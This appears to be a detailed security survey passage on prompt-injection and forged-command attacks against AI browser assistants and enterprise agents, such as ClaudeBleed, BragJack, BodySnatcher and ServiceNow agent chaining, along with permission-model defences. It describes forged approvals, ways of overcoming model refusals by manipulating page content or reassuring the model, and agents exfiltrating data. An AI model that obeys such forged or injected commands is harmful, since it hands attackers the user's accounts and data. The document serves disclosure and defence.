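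One of those claude.ai subdomains hosted components from Arkose Labs, which supplied Anthropic's CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Koi found that an old version of one component was still online. It accepted messages without checking which website sent them, and it inserted text from those messages into its page as code. An attacker could therefore run a script on the subdomain, a flaw called cross-site scripting.

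The attacker's page could load the old component in an invisible frame and use it to send a prompt to the extension. In Koi's demonstration, the prompt led Claude to steal a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the victim's chat history or sent email in their name.

The browser correctly labeled the message with the subdomain's origin, but the extension wrongly trusted that origin as much as claude.ai. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the subdomain from reading a claude.ai page, but the extension let the same script direct an assistant with access to the user's other accounts.

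Koi reported the flaw to Anthropic on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a fix that made the extension accept these messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai. Koi tested the new version three days later and found that it blocked the attack. The Hacker News reported the findings in March 2026 and listed the fixed version as 1.0.41.

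The exact check closed the route because the attacker controlled a script on the subdomain but could not change the origin that the browser attached to its messages. Under the old rule, a flaw on any claude.ai subdomain could give an attacker control of the assistant, even if the flaw was in another company's code or a forgotten file. An attacker now needs to run a script on claude.ai itself.

Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk while the faulty component stayed online. Koi reported the component to Arkose Labs on February 3, and Arkose Labs fixed it on February 19. This second fix protected users who had not updated the extension. Koi retested on February 24 and found both problems resolved.

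The exact check still trusts every script that runs on claude.ai, including any added by another extension, as in the later ClaudeBleed attack. Anthropic could probably have restricted the channel further. If the introduction needed only a few demonstration tasks, the web page could have sent a task number instead of a prompt, so a forged message could have started only one of those demonstrations.

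### Keeping prefilled prompts without running them blindly

Prefilled prompts are useful, so vendors have reason to keep them. A teacher can send a class the same question, a software company can add a help-page button that opens an assistant with the relevant query, and a user can bookmark a prompt for a daily task. Varonis acknowledges that prefilled prompts save effort and support automation. It recommends that vendors treat them as untrusted input and does not ask them to remove the feature.

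The simplest change is to put a link's prompt in the input box and wait for the user to press send. This follows the web's older convention and adds one click or keypress. It also stops attacks that depend on the prompt running before the user has seen it, such as CometJacking and Reprompt.

But the software has to apply the rule everywhere. By the time Varonis published CoSnitch in August 2026, the prompt in a Copilot link only filled the text box by default. The researchers found that an undocumented setting in the link could still make Copilot send the prompt automatically. They learned of the setting from Copilot's replies explaining why automatic sending was impossible. Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, recorded no exploitation, and patched it on August 18, 2026. Oasis Security found a similar inconsistency in another assistant, whose website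 waited for the user to send the prompt but whose desktop app sent it automatically.

The box also has to show the whole prompt. In Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, a link to claude.ai filled the box with text that included invisible instructions, so a user could read everything on display and still send instructions they hadn't seen. Anthropic has fixed this flaw. Even visible instructions could go unnoticed in a very long prompt, since few people will read to the end.

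A user can press enter deliberately without intending to give a command. Olejnik describes an attack on Atlas, which used one bar for both web addresses and instructions to the assistant. If the user pasted something that looked like a link but was not a valid address, Atlas treated it as a command, even though the user only meant to open a page. Filling the box therefore has some of the same limits as an approval prompt, because both depend on the user understanding what they are about to allow.

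A notice such as "this prompt came from a link" would help the user judge whether to trust the prompt. It takes almost no effort to add and lets legitimate links keep working. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could put a prompt into the user's session with Atlassian's assistant Rovo with no warning, request for confirmation or label marking its source. One click was usually enough to make Rovo retrieve and summarise sensitive company data. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

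None of these reports tests whether people would heed a notice, and many would probably ignore it after seeing it on a few harmless links. The label may be more useful to the software. If the software records that a prompt came from a link, it can distinguish a forged command from one the user typed and apply stricter rules, without relying on the user or the model to notice anything.

The strictest of these rules would disable tools for any prompt that arrives by link. The assistant could still answer a general question, but it could not search the user's mail, fetch a web address or write to memory. That would have blocked the main steps of Reprompt and RovoBlast, including Rovo's use of a research agent that could browse outside websites. For complete protection, the software would also have to withhold the user's stored memory and chat history and stop the reply from loading outside images,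 since SearchLeak used an image to get data out.

Disabling tools for linked prompts removes the most functionality. A link that asks an assistant to summarise the user's unread mail is useless without access to the mail. A vendor could turn the tools back on after the user reviews the prompt, but the protection would then depend on that review again. Restoring them just because the user types a second message would also be unsafe, as the link's text would still be in the context and could affect what the model does next. A sensible compromise might be to run linked prompts without tools by default and ask the user to start a new conversation for anything that needs private data. The restriction would have to last for the whole first conversation, because Reprompt got past a Copilot safeguard that covered only the first request.

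## Commands forged by extensions and compromised browser processes

A browser extension can also forge a user command, because it runs in the same browser as the assistant. Chrome limits each extension to the websites and functions that the user agreed to when installing it. For example, an extension that changes the colours of one website has no access to the user's mail. But if an assistant that can read the mail takes the user's requests on that website, the extension can read the mail too by sending the assistant a forged command.

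If the assistant accepts an extension's commands as the user's, the extension can use the assistant's access in addition to its own. It gains most when it has few permissions and the assistant has many. It may not gain all of the assistant's access, since the assistant may refuse a command or ask for approval.

### Writing in the prompt box

In 2025, LayerX described a simple version of this attack, which it called "Man in the Prompt". Most web assistants take requests through a text box that is part of the page. An extension that can run a script on the page can read what the user typed in the box and add its own text. The page then sends all of it as the user's request.

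LayerX demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and on Gemini's side panel in Google Workspace. In the ChatGPT test, the extension got answers through the user's account and then deleted the conversation from the chat history. The extension could reach more data through Gemini, which appears in a panel inside Gmail, Docs and other Google applications but can search everything the user can open in Workspace, including contacts, meeting summaries and files shared by colleagues. An attacker can also use Gemini to produce, for instance, a list of all of a company's customers without having to copy and read thousands of files.

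LayerX told Google about the problem but did not report a fix. A complete fix would be hard to design because extensions are supposed to change web pages. Chrome's store offers apparently legitimate extensions that save prompts and insert them into the prompt box, which requires the same access as the attack. LayerX also found that 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. Those figures show how many people could be exposed, but not how many have a malicious extension.

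Moving the prompt box to a panel outside the web page would stop other extensions from typing in it, but this only helps if the panel doesn't also accept commands from a web page.

### ClaudeBleed

Anthropic's Claude extension has a separate panel of this kind, but it also accepted prompts from claude.ai. In April 2026, LayerX found that other extensions could send prompts the same way and named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

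After ShadowPrompt, Anthropic had restricted this channel to messages from the exact origin claude.ai. But the browser gives that origin to every script that runs as part of the page, including scripts that other extensions add. LayerX's extension ran a script on claude.ai, so Claude's extension trusted the script's prompts.

LayerX used the flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email in the user's name and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. LayerX describes its extension as having no permissions. It requested none of the special permissions available to extensions, but it still had to be able to run a script on claude.ai.

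Claude asked for approval before sensitive actions, but LayerX forged the approvals. Claude also consistently refused some actions, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders. The researchers overcame these refusals by changing the page Claude was looking at so that a risky action appeared harmless. An extension normally has to run a script on a page to change it, so this part of the demonstration probably required access to more sites than claude.ai. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who considered this manipulation more sophisticated than the forged prompt and argued that monitoring an agent's prompts is therefore not enough.

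LayerX reported the flaw on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that part and added approval requests in Claude's panel. Another extension could not click those requests, because the panel runs separately from web pages.

LayerX found two gaps in this fix. Forged prompts still worked as before if the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. An attacker could also start a session that behaved this way even if the user had chosen to approve actions. The update added a check on Claude's actions, but the extension still did not identify which program had sent the prompt.

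Later in May, Anthropic stopped accepting free text through the channel. According to The Hacker News, a message from claude.ai could then only select one of nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises for new users, three involved DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. This was a considerable improvement because an attacker could no longer write the command. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that the change didn't limit who could send a request. In July 2026, The Hacker News confirmed Manifold's finding that other extensions could still start the fixed tasks in the then-current version.

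Manifold had reported this to Anthropic on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the underlying problem. It then marked its internal report as resolved before June 9. By July 14 it had made no public statement about Manifold's findings, so outsiders could not tell whether it planned another fix or had decided to accept the remaining risk.

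The product has since changed. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that on several paid plans the panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. By default, these sessions approve actions automatically after a classifier checks each one for risk and for signs of hidden instructions. The guide names instructions hidden in web content as the biggest risk and does not discuss commands from other extensions. The classifier might stop a forged command to send files to a stranger, but it would have more trouble with a forged request to summarise the inbox, because the user could easily have made the same request.

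### BragJack and Chrome's Gemini panel

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the company Forever Security published a set of attacks called BragJack on five products: Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), each product has a browser component that can, for example, view the screen, open files or click on pages. The component takes its commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. An extension cannot command the component directly, but it can change web pages, so Weizman's extension put its own code into the trusted page.

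Of the attacks on the five products, only the one on Chrome had been made public before. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published an account of the same flaw (CVE-2026-0628), and Weizman had presented it in March 2026 under the name GlicJack. Because these accounts describe the same flaw, they are not evidence of separate problems in Chrome.

Chrome allows extensions to change the Gemini page in an ordinary tab, where they gain little by doing so because the page has only the powers of a website. Unit 42 explains that the flaw was serious because Chrome also failed to stop extensions from changing the same page in its Gemini panel, where the page had access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone.

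In Unit 42's demonstration, the extension turned on the camera and microphone without asking the user, read local files, took screenshots of other websites and displayed a phishing page inside the panel. The user only had to open the Gemini panel. Unit 42 reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

The Chrome attack did not need a forged user command. The extension's code used the panel's powers directly, without going through the model, so no amount of training would have helped. In the other four products, the extension did control the assistant. The table gives Forever Security's results:

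| Product | Controlled the assistant | Read local files | Other access | Bounty paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 |

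Comet fared worst because Perplexity had given its assistant such broad powers. The differences between the rows mostly reflect what each assistant could do before the attack, so they are a poor guide to how well each vendor protected its assistant.

Google and Microsoft have issued patches. For Comet, Opera Neon and Claude, Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, mentions only bounties, which suggest that the vendors took the reports seriously but not that they have fixed the flaws. The findings for these three products also rest on Forever Security's own account. None of the five attacks is known to have been used against real victims.

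Microsoft's advisory does not clearly confirm the takeover of Edge's assistant that Forever Security reported, or show that the patch prevents it. The advisory (Microsoft, 2026) credits Weizman with CVE-2026-55945, which Microsoft fixed in early July in version 150.0.4078.48. It rates the flaw 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the Chrome flaw. It describes a timing error that could reveal the contents of files if the user tapped twice on deceptive or invisible parts of a form. Forever Security's results instead list a takeover that needed no clicks and gave no access to files. The advisory may cover only part of what Weizman reported.

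### An attacker who controls a renderer process

An attacker does not always need an extension. Lee and colleagues studied an attacker who gets the victim's browser to open a hostile page, then exploits a browser bug to take over the renderer process displaying it. The attacker can then run any code inside that process, but site isolation should still keep other websites out of reach.

The researchers tested two browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, which as far as they knew were the only open-source ones of their kind still in active development. They also tested seven Chrome extensions: Nanobrowser, Sider, Eko, Magical, WebPilot, HARPA AI and Bardeen. To find extensions, they searched Chrome's store for "AI agent" in October 2025 and checked the first 40 results, then added others that were popular on GitHub. Sider had six million users.

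The first of two attacks forges user commands. Chrome keeps a page's own scripts away from the content script's channel to the background program, but it cannot keep out an attacker who controls the page's whole process. That attacker can imitate the message the panel sends when a user types a request, and the assistants' background programs passed the forged prompts to the model.

The second attack takes stored data without involving the model. By default, Chrome lets an extension's content scripts read much of what the extension has saved. When a request for this data arrives, the browser checks that the extension's content script is loaded in the process that sent it. On a page where the assistant is active, this check passes even if the attacker's code in that process made the request, because the browser cannot distinguish it from the content script.

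Eight of the nine products accepted forged prompts, and all nine exposed stored data:

| What the attacker could do | Products affected, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| **With a forged prompt** | |
| Read content from other websites | 8 |
| Open web addresses | 5 |
| Have the assistant use its chat history | 4 |
| Click buttons and enter text | 3 |
| **By reading stored data** | |
| Get the user's access key for the model | 7 |
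| Get the chat history | 5 |
| Get the user's email address | 3 |
| Get the user's name | 2 |

The gaps in the upper half come mostly from missing features. In every product, a forged prompt could trigger whatever a genuine one could. WebPilot resisted only because it does little more than read and summarise certain pages, and it still exposed its access key and chat history. HARPA AI kept its data in storage that content scripts cannot open, but it also gave those scripts a channel for requesting the data, which undid the protection.

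Two demonstrations show how attackers could combine these powers. In BrowserOS, a hostile page obtained the abstract of an unpublished paper from a test copy of HotCRP, a site for submitting conference papers. In Nanobrowser, the attack first took the chat history, which showed that the user had been looking for job candidates. The assistant then wrote a phishing email about recruitment and sent it from the user's Gmail account. The recipient would have had good reason to trust the email because it came from a real account and matched what the sender was doing.

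The tests used an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, with two known bugs. They are strong evidence of what an attacker could do after taking over a renderer process, but they do not measure how often attackers succeed in taking one over. To estimate how common suitable bugs are, the researchers looked at Chrome flaws published from January 2023 to December 2025. On average, at least one every two months allowed an attacker to run code in a renderer process. Google patches these bugs, so the attacker needs either a new one or a victim whose browser is out of date. The risk is probably higher in small AI browsers if they are slow to adopt Chromium's security updates.

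### Checking who sent a prompt

Lee and colleagues' main fix is to have the background program accept prompts only from the panel's own origin and address. A forged prompt from a hostile page carries that page's origin, which the attacker cannot change, so the background program discards it.

The same rule would have stopped ClaudeBleed, because the messages came from claude.ai and not from the Claude extension's panel. But it would also have stopped Anthropic's website from starting tasks in the extension, a feature Anthropic wanted. LayerX suggested keeping a channel but accepting messages only from listed extensions, or requiring signed requests. A signature would help only if other scripts on claude.ai could not obtain the key or get the page to sign a request for them, which is hard to guarantee when they run as part of the same page. Keeping commands out of web pages is safer, and Anthropic's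 fixed tasks are a step in that direction.

Checking the sender would not have been enough in Chrome's case, because the page in the Gemini panel was Google's page, at the right address, with an extension's code added to it. For a sender check to work, the browser also has to stop extensions from changing the panel. This is easier if the panel's code comes with the browser or the assistant's extension, where other extensions normally cannot alter it. Loading the panel from a website presumably lets a vendor update it more quickly, but then the browser must protect that page more strictly than the same page in a tab.

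Stored data needs a separate fix because stealing it doesn't involve a prompt. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping it in storage that only the extension's own pages and background program can read. If a content script needs a setting, the background program can supply it from a short list of harmless items, such as the colour theme. Sider's content script read the user's access key only to check whether a model was available, which the background program could have checked without revealing the key.

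Developers can make these repairs with little effort and without redesigning their products. The repairs work only if the attacker has not taken over the panel or the background program, and hostile text in a page still requires other defences, such as the action checker that the researchers also built. By the time the paper appeared, BrowserOS had fixed the reported flaws, but the other developers had not replied. BrowserOS later changed how requests reach its assistant, and Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in the new design that an attacker could exploit without compromising a renderer process. Developers therefore have to repeat the sender check for every new channel that can carry a prompt.

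### How much the assistant adds to an existing breach

One objection to this research is that it assumes the attacker has already broken into the browser. Malicious extensions can do great harm without any assistant. Cubbins (2026), in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords*, reported that Chrome and Edge extensions disabled security controls and stole saved logins. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, accepts that a malicious extension is "already a serious compromise", since it can read sensitive pages and act through the user's accounts.

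The objection is largely right about extensions that can access every website. Such an extension can already read the user's Gmail when it is open in a tab, so *E* contains most of what the assistant can reach on the web. The assistant still makes the theft easier, because it can search and summarise for the attacker, but it exposes few additional accounts.

ClaudeBleed let an extension that could run only on claude.ai reach the user's Gmail, Drive and GitHub, which the user had never given it access to. Company software that rates extensions by their permissions would probably have rated it low-risk.

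Even an extension with access to every website can gain further access by controlling an assistant that reaches beyond the web. Chrome's Gemini panel, for example, could access local files, the camera and the microphone. Weizman later examined Claude Dispatch, which sends tasks from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop application. An extension that controlled claude.ai could use Dispatch to run programs on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. A malicious extension on a home computer could therefore reach an employee's work laptop. Weizman reported this on May 14, 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, though Weizman says other Claude features have the same underlying weakness.

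The Dispatch test also showed that a model's caution is a weaker defence against this kind of attacker. Claude at first hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but went ahead after the researchers, posing as the user, reassured it. Weizman calls this "prompt forcing". An attacker who hides instructions in a web page usually has to write them in advance, but one who controls the channel between user and assistant can read each reply and write the next message to overcome the model's hesitation.

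An assistant most clearly extends an attacker's reach when the attacker controls a renderer process, because site isolation was designed for that situation. Without an assistant, the attacker can reach only one site and needs another bug to escape the sandbox that restricts the process. Lee and colleagues describe such an escape as notoriously difficult. A vulnerable assistant makes the escape unnecessary for many purposes, since the attacker can send it a prompt to open another site.

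AI may be making sandbox escapes easier. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude built working exploits that escaped Chrome's sandbox in controlled tests. If more attackers could do this, they would have less need to go through the assistant. But AI that can find sandbox escapes can probably also find renderer bugs, and any one of those would be enough by itself to attack a browser with a vulnerable assistant.

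The risk also depends on how often attackers get a malicious extension into someone's browser. Unit 42 reports that the number of malicious extensions in the stores has grown in recent years, and that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent harmful updates to existing users. If an assistant in the same browser accepts the extension's commands, a user or employer estimating the damage from such an update has to count the assistant's permissions as well as the extension's.

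## Whose permissions the assistant uses

An attacker who steers an assistant can do only what the assistant can do, which depends on whose permissions the software uses when it runs a tool. These may be the permissions of the user, the application or, in some business products, the employee who built the assistant.

### Hardy's confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory. It could also write debugging information to any file the customer named.

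Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to every file in one directory so that it could save its statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging information to that file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

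Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to use for a given request. Extra checks in the compiler would not have solved this. Banning the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and banning the whole directory would block people who had a right to use it. Tymshare then let programs select one of two authorities before each request, but some applications soon needed more than two.

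Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who knew only the billing file's name would have no capability for that file to supply.

An assistant in a business application involves four parties. The user makes requests and has access to some of the data. The application holds the data and may have its own identity, called a service account, with more access than any one user. The assistant, like the compiler in Hardy's story, acts with authority from the user, the application or both. The fourth party is whoever wrote the content the assistant reads, such as a support ticket or an invoice, and has no counterpart in Hardy's story. This person never runs the assistant and gives it no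 authority, but can influence how it uses the authority of others.

A user can trick the assistant into using the application's authority, much as Tymshare's customer did with the compiler. An outside author can also trick it into using the user's authority, making the user the victim.

Tymshare's first repair would work less well here. The compiler's programmers knew which code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could choose the right authority for each. A language model produces all its tool calls in the same way. If it had to choose an authority after reading hostile text, the text could influence that choice, so the user or the surrounding software has to limit the model's authority.

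### An invented example

Suppose a company holds 4,000 expense reports, and one employee is allowed to read only her own 12. She asks the assistant whether her report from a March trip is missing a receipt. The assistant needs to read only that report to answer. The report has a hotel invoice attached, and someone at the hotel has hidden instructions for the assistant in the invoice.

If the instructions work, the assistant's permissions determine how many reports it can read:

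| Permission | Reports it can read | Beyond the employee's access | Beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account with access to everything | 4,000 | 3,988 | 3,999 |
| Delegated permission equal to the employee's | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Permission limited to the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the service account, the developer might instruct the model to show employees only their own reports. But the model can fail to follow that instruction, and the database would still return any report the model requested. A service account is much safer if the application's ordinary code adds the employee's identity to every query and removes other people's reports before the model receives the results. The account could still read 4,000 reports, but the assistant could obtain only 12, so this would work like delegated permission.

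Delegated permission lets the assistant act on behalf of one user and do only what that user may do. It protects the company well against the employee herself, because even if she tricks the assistant, it can open only reports that she can already open.

Delegated permission protects the employee less well against the hotel. Let *U* be everything the employee may do and *A* everything the attacker could already do. An attacker who steers an assistant with delegated permission gains at most *U* \ *A*, the part of the employee's access that the attacker lacked. This is nothing if the attacker is the employee, but nearly all of *U*, including all 12 reports, if the attacker is the hotel. *U* also includes actions, so if the employee can submit claims or change the bank account for her repayments, the assistant can too, and the expense system will treat the action as hers.

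The protection also depends on how much the user can access. For a finance director who is allowed to read all 4,000 reports, delegated permission exposes as much as the service account does. An attacker therefore has reason to place instructions where an assistant will read them on behalf of someone with broad access.

Task-limited permission works like Hardy's capability. The software gives the assistant read access to the March report alone and withdraws it when the task ends. The invoice can name other reports, but a name alone would not let the assistant open them. The assistant could still give a false answer about the March report, or send the report to someone if it had a tool for that. The product-recommendation attack by Wang and colleagues likewise needed no added permissions, because the assistant misused access it legitimately had.

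Setting the limit can be difficult. If the employee opens the March report and clicks a button to ask about it, the application can identify the report before the model reads anything. If she asks which of her reports lacks a receipt, the assistant needs access to all 12. If the model chooses the reports after reading the invoice, the attacker may influence the choice, which makes the limit much less effective.

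### How one product sets these limits

ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use for support tickets and other internal requests, offers settings close to these arrangements. An "AI user" is a fixed identity whose roles (named sets of permissions) are the same whoever starts the agent. A "dynamic user" takes its roles from the person who starts the agent. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, from ServiceNow, describes the dynamic user as the default and suggests an AI user only for a specific need, such as a task that requires more access than the person has.

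A third setting, role masking, narrows the dynamic user's permissions. The administrator lists the roles that the agent may use, and the agent receives only those that the person also has. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that masking can apply first to a whole workflow and then to each agent in it. If *R* is the person's set of roles, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the lists for the workflow and the agent, the agent runs with *R* ∩ *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, later releases made role masking a required setting.

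Role masking would protect the finance director's other systems while the assistant worked on expenses. But a role usually covers a whole kind of record, so an agent with the role for reading expense reports could probably still read all of the director's 4,000 reports. Role masking is therefore stricter than plain delegated permission but less precise than permission for one report.

A separate access list determines who may start an agent. ServiceNow warns administrators not to confuse this list with limits on what the agent can do. When a workflow that runs as an AI user calls its next agent, the software checks the AI user's identity instead of the person's. Someone with few permissions who is allowed to start the workflow can therefore trigger agents that they could not start directly.

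### Agents that run with their maker's access

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without writing code. The employee who builds one, called the maker, can connect its tools through their own account. Everyone who uses the agent then works with the maker's access. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten common mistakes it has seen in customers' agents. Makers often choose the setting for convenience during testing and leave it in place when they publish the agent.

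It isn't entirely clear how often makers have to choose to use their own credentials, rather than getting that setting by default. Microsoft says the default for connectors and flows, which link agents to other services, is the end user's credentials, and Copilot Studio warns makers who switch to their own. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, however, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says tool connections use the maker's credentials by default. The two accounts may concern different tools, since Microsoft also acknowledges in its list of mistakes that author authentication, which uses the maker's credentials, is the default for "certain tools". An administrator would have to check each tool to be sure.

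To address this problem, Microsoft (2025) announced that from October 30, 2025, administrators could require agents to use the end user's credentials. The requirement is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, it applies immediately to every tool of every agent in the chosen environment, and users have to sign in to the connected services themselves. If a user lacks permission for something, the agent cannot do it for them.

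Microsoft warns that the requirement will cause agents that run on a schedule or in the background to fail, because nobody is there to sign in. A company that wants an agent to sort invoices overnight therefore needs to give it a standing identity. A dedicated service account with access only to the invoices would be safer than an employee's personal account, which may have access to much more. Microsoft's *RM566873* (2026), a roadmap entry from July, describes a further control, then in development, that would stop people from sharing agents that depend on maker credentials.

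A test by Tenable shows why instructions to the model cannot replace permissions. Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and gave it invented customer records. A simple prompt injection led it to disclose several customers' records, including credit card details. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, the attack also bypassed the agent's identity checks and reduced the price of a trip to $0. If the tool had returned only the signed-in customer's records, the same prompt could not have exposed anyone else's card details.

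Some attackers don't need an account. Capsule Security found that agents built with Copilot Studio and with Salesforce's Agentforce could follow instructions that an outsider had typed into a form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the Salesforce form was a public page for prospective customers, and that the agent could email out data about other prospects. In the Microsoft case, the form was in SharePoint, which companies use to store and share files, and the agent could send customer data to an attacker's address. The person filling in the form had no access to this data, so both attacks relied on the agent's access. Both companies have patched the flaws, but OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) notes that such attacks are difficult to prevent completely.

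### Two attacks on ServiceNow

Delegated permission would have prevented most of those leaks, but two findings by AppOmni, which sells security for business software, show its limits.

The first, published in November 2025, concerned ServiceNow's Now Assist agents, which by default run with the permissions of the person who starts them. AppOmni used an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. It put instructions in a ticket, which an administrator then asked an agent to categorise. The agent brought in a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into AppOmni's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

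The agents always stayed within the administrator's permissions. The attacker gained access because the administrator could read both tickets, just as the hotel in the invented example did through the employee. In other tests, an agent gave a user the administrator role or emailed data out of the company.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow considered this behaviour intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. AppOmni recommended having a person supervise sensitive actions and keeping powerful agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on them. Role masking should also help by removing roles that ticket sorting does not need. But it might not have protected the confidential ticket, because an agent that sorts tickets needs to read them.

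AppOmni disclosed the second finding, BodySnatcher, in January 2026. It involved forged user commands to ServiceNow's Virtual Agent, a chatbot that employees can use from Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow has to verify which program sent each outside message and which employee it comes from. AppOmni found that new connections for AI agents failed at both, because they used the same secret key for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of the employee's identity. An attacker with the key could therefore give commands as any employee whose email address they knew, without a password or a second sign-in step.

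AppOmni considered the impersonation alone a fairly small risk, because the older chatbot followed fixed workflows and sent its replies to an address the attacker did not control. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious, because one of them could create records in any table of the company's system. In AppOmni's demonstration, it created a new account with full administrator rights. The agent requested confirmation, but the attacker could supply it through the same channel.

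Delegated permission failed here because the software limited the agent to what the administrator could do, even though the administrator had not sent the command. In ClaudeBleed, too, the assistant used a real user's access to carry out someone else's commands.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the keys and removing the powerful agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install an update. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists ServiceNow's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

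AppOmni warns that customers could recreate the problem in their own agents and connections. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity when someone links an outside account, because even a unique key can leak. It also recommends turning off unused agents, since Virtual Agent could start any active agent the impersonated employee had permission to use, even one the company had never made available in chat.

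### Why browser assistants inherit so many accounts

A browser assistant usually works through the user's existing sessions on the websites it visits. Trail of Bits found that the agentic browsers it tested automatically reused the user's cookies when the agent made a request. A company can create a separate identity for an agent in its own software, but a browser assistant usually has no such identity on the websites it visits.

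A site treats requests with the user's cookies as the user's own, so it generally cannot give the assistant less access than the user. A bank can require another check before a transfer, but it would normally show the account balance to the assistant as well as the user.

The employee in the invented example would expose far more than 12 reports if she used a browser assistant instead of one built into the expense system. The assistant might also be able to open her email, bank account and medical records, even though the task needs only one report. Each site would enforce her permissions correctly, but the assistant would have the combined access of all her accounts.

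Trail of Bits recommends running the assistant's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies and asking the user to sign in again when a task needs an account. The assistant would then have access only to the accounts the user signs in to for that task. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this removes much of the convenience. It also suggests giving the assistant a separate tool for each service, such as one only for Gmail, but a browser might then need dozens of them.

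### Which combinations of tools let data out

In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a way to work out what an attacker could do with a given set of tools. It divides the assistant's surroundings into four trust zones:

- **Chat context:** the conversation and the parts of the assistant that run on the user's computer.
- **Third-party servers:** the assistant's remote components, chiefly the model when another company runs it.
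- **Browsing origins:** the websites that hold the user's data, each of which is a separate zone.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including sites and documents that an attacker controls.

A tool can move data between zones. Trail of Bits identifies four classes of movement that can violate the boundaries:

| Class | Data moves from | Data moves to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | Reading an unfamiliar web page or PDF |
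| CTX_IN | Browsing origins | Chat context | Reading the user's mail or browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context | Browsing origins | Signing in to a site or adding to the history |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context | External network | Opening a web address that contains data |

Prompt injection alone lets an attacker put false information in the assistant's answers. In one test, a document led an assistant to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. Such an attack doesn't leak private data, but the user may act on the false answer.

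Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker take whatever is already in the conversation. That may be harmless, or it may include private messages the user has just asked the assistant to summarise. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Instagram, where a hostile direct message led an assistant to leak contact names and parts of other messages.

With CTX_IN as well, the attacker no longer has to wait for the user to bring up something private. The assistant can fetch data from another site where the user is signed in and send it out. A tool can also provide CTX_IN without opening an account page. In another test, the assistant inferred the user's location from personalised search results.

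INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN can lead to a data leak later, although it does not send data out immediately. Trail of Bits got an assistant to sign the user in to the attacker's account. If the user then mistook the account for their own, the attacker could read anything they entered there. REV_CTX_IN can also take the place of CTX_OUT if the attacker can read the site the assistant writes to. In Brave's test of Comet, for example, the assistant posted the stolen login code in a public Reddit reply.

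Breaking these combinations by removing CTX_OUT is difficult because almost any outside request can carry some information. Trail of Bits leaked data even through tools that could contact only approved sites. It proposes restricting requests according to which origins have contributed to the conversation.

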